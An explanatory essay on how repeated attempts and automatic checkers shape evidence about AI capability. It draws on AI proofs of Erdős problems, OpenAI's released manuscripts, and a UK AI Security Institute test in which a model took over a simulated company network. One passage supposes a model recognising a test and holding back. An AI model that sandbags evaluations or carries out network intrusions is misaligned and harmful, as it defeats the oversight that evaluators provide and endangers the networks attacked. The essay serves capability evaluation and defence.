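Early work on repeated sampling showed how much depends on the checker. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a language model up to 250 attempts to repair each of a set of real software faults. It repaired 15.9% of them on one attempt and 56% at least once in 250, and automatic tests could pick out the working repairs. On mathematics problems without such a checker, more attempts also made a right answer more likely to appear, but methods for choosing it, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after about 100 attempts. Those models are long out of date, but users of stronger models still have to find the right answer among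 the wrong ones.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős* how Epoch AI gave these problems to five AI models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

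The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Epoch's checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, using only a short list of permitted assumptions. It runs separately from the model so that the model can't tamper with it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely contains bugs, but Epoch expects them to let a wrong proof through extremely rarely. This is about as close to $f = 0$ as a checker gets. Accepting disproofs also gives the model a correct answer to find when a conjecture is false. If a test accepts only an example of some object and no such object exists, every accepted answer is a checker error. With $f$ at 0.1%, 1,000 attempts at such a problem have a 63% chance of producing at least one accepted answer.

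GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The table counts all of Astra's completed attempts at problems it either solved or tried more than once.

| Problem | Outcome | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
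| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 per attempt by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, which is modest for a result worthy of a good journal. But $10,000 is the wrong budget for a particular problem, because Astra plainly had a high chance of solving problem 74 and a much lower chance on most others. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would happen about once in 1.4 billion cases if every attempt had a 3% chance. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

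The six disproofs of problem 74 appear to use three distinct arguments, so Astra seems able to solve that problem reliably rather than by one lucky route. A mathematician could not have known this beforehand, and had to pay for the failed attempts on other problems to find out.

Requiring proofs in Lean also causes some correct answers to fail. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

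### The missing failures

Companies announcing mathematical breakthroughs have often left out their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results from its Astra model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

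A correct proof is still correct if failed attempts go unreported, but without the number of attempts, nobody can estimate how much work the next proof will take.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

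If each family settled one problem, and all were correct, the success rate would be about 9%. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a family may contain only partial progress and computers have checked only some of the proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

For the rest, the formula for checkers shows that even a fairly strict filter can let through many errors when most answers are wrong. As an invented example, suppose that the model answered 4,000 problems and got 400 right. If OpenAI's selection process kept all the right answers and 2% of the 3,600 wrong ones, 72 of the 472 published results would be wrong, or about 15%.

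OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them. A sign error broke the argument in one, and the other two relied on that argument (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, since mathematicians had read few of the manuscripts closely.

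Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also asks OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Outsiders could then see which kinds of problem the model tends to solve.

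The evidence is better for results that somebody has checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. At least 12 problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests were therefore solved within two months. This shows how quickly a list of failures can go out of date, but not that Astra could have found the solutions, because they came from other systems or people with different resources.

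### When people do the checking

Most mathematics is not written in Lean, and reading a proof takes an expert's time. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about was wrong (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

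In the challenge's second round, thirty referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission passed, so the reviewing was worthwhile. If only one submission in a hundred had been right, each correct proof would have required 200 to 300 expert reviews. Cheap computing does little to reduce the amount of reviewing, so a mathematician might reasonably prefer a model that makes fewer attempts and gets a larger share of them right.

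Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics, rests on firm foundations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians can't use the result until the committee and others have checked the proof.

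### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean checks a formal statement, but a person has to make sure that the statement expresses the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about the ten results of August, and adds that a mathematician must also judge whether a result matters. Lean also does not check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature.

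A subtler problem is that a valid Lean proof can differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof even though the original argument was wrong.

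Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's most famous proof, published in September, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. At one point the written paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five, and the code reaches it by a different calculation. They say that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, but they do not say that the proof is wrong.

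The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Anders Hansen himself thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate in other work can't rely on the Lean check and will have to verify the estimate separately.

### A simulated attack on a network

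A computer intruder may also need only one success, and can usually tell easily when an attempt has worked, such as when a stolen password opens an account. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had AI agents try to take over a simulated company network. The attack took many steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model did so in 6 of 10.

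Ten attempts are too few to show how much better the later version was. Two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the earlier result is worrying even on a low estimate of the model's skill. Three successes in ten give a 95% lower bound of about 9% on its success rate, and at that rate an attacker who could keep trying would need about 11 attempts on average to succeed.

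The simulation left out much of what protects a real company. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the usual security software, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. So the result is good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but weak evidence about a well-defended one. Some real networks are nearly as exposed as the simulated one.

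### When failure is evidence of inability

If the model had failed all ten times, that would not have shown it was incapable of the attack, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A model with a success rate of 0.3% would fail ten tests in a row 97% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

More attempts alone would not settle the question, because they may all share the same handicap. In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen remarked of the language model GPT-3 that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A bad answer may come from a badly worded prompt, and another user may find a better one. A success proves the presence of knowledge only if luck could hardly have produced it, as with Kenny's tightrope walk. A complete network takeover or a valid proof of an open problem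 meets that condition.

Evaluators can make a failure more informative by removing other explanations for it. They can give the model good tools, a large budget and help from experts, much as psychologists taught chimpanzees sign language before concluding that the animals could not learn grammar. They can also train the model on similar tasks. If it still never succeeds, a lack of ability becomes a much better explanation. Training also makes the test more realistic, because anyone who steals a model or downloads a freely available one can train it further, for instance by reinforcing its occasional successes.

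Testing each stage separately helps evaluators estimate success rates that are too low to measure directly. Suppose an attack has five stages and a model passes each 20% of the time. If the stages are independent, the model completes the whole attack about once in 3,000 attempts. Evaluators would probably see nothing but failures in a few hundred full trials, but a few dozen trials of each stage would reveal the 20% success rate. If the model never passes one essential stage, despite training and expert help, that is fairly strong evidence that it cannot complete the attack alone. A person who can do that stage may still use the model for the others.

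A model may also recognise the test and hold back. If it does, even a very long run of failures would be poor evidence that it cannot do the task, and more generous test conditions would not necessarily help.

All such evidence is about a particular model with particular tools. Four models scored zero on Bloom's problems in September, but each had only one attempt per problem. A model that fails problem 74 once could still have a success rate of up to 95% on it.

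### Attackers and defenders

An attacker that succeeds 30% of the time is alarming if it can choose among many companies. If it attacks 100 similar networks once each, it will break into about 30. A defender that stops only 30% of attacks is nearly useless, because the other 70% get through. A defender needs about a 99.9% chance of stopping each attack to have a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attacks.

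This advantage shrinks if failed attacks have consequences. Suppose that each failure leads to detection with probability $d$, and that detection ends the attack for good. On every attempt the attacker succeeds with probability $p$, gets caught with probability $(1-p)d$, or tries again. The probability of eventual success is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d},$$

which is the formula for checkers with $d$ in place of $f$.

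| Chance that a failure leads to detection | Attacker with a 30% success rate | Attacker with a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

Moderate detection nearly eliminates the threat from an attacker who rarely succeeds, but does far less against one who succeeds 30% of the time. A defender who relies on detection therefore has reason to worry when a model's success rate rises from 1% to 30%, even though an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed at either rate. The calculation also assumes that detection ends the attack. A criminal caught by one company may move to the next, unless the companies share what they learn or the AI provider closes the account.

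Retrying can be slow and dangerous even when nobody is watching. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might spend months on each attempt, risk injury, and have no safe way to test the result. A 1% success rate is therefore much less useful to that person than to a hacker. That rate still matters, because one success could cause enormous harm and more than one group might try.

Defenders can also benefit from repeated attempts. A software company can have an AI agent search its code for security flaws before release. Failed searches do no harm at that stage, and a working demonstration confirms each flaw. Suppose the code has ten flaws and each search has an independent 30% chance of finding any given one. A single search almost never finds all ten, but twenty searches together have a 99% chance of doing so. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the company still has the harder task. It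 can still succeed if it searches first and customers install the repairs before anyone else finds the same flaws. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, as some of Bloom's problems were much harder for Astra, twenty searches may keep finding the same easy ones.
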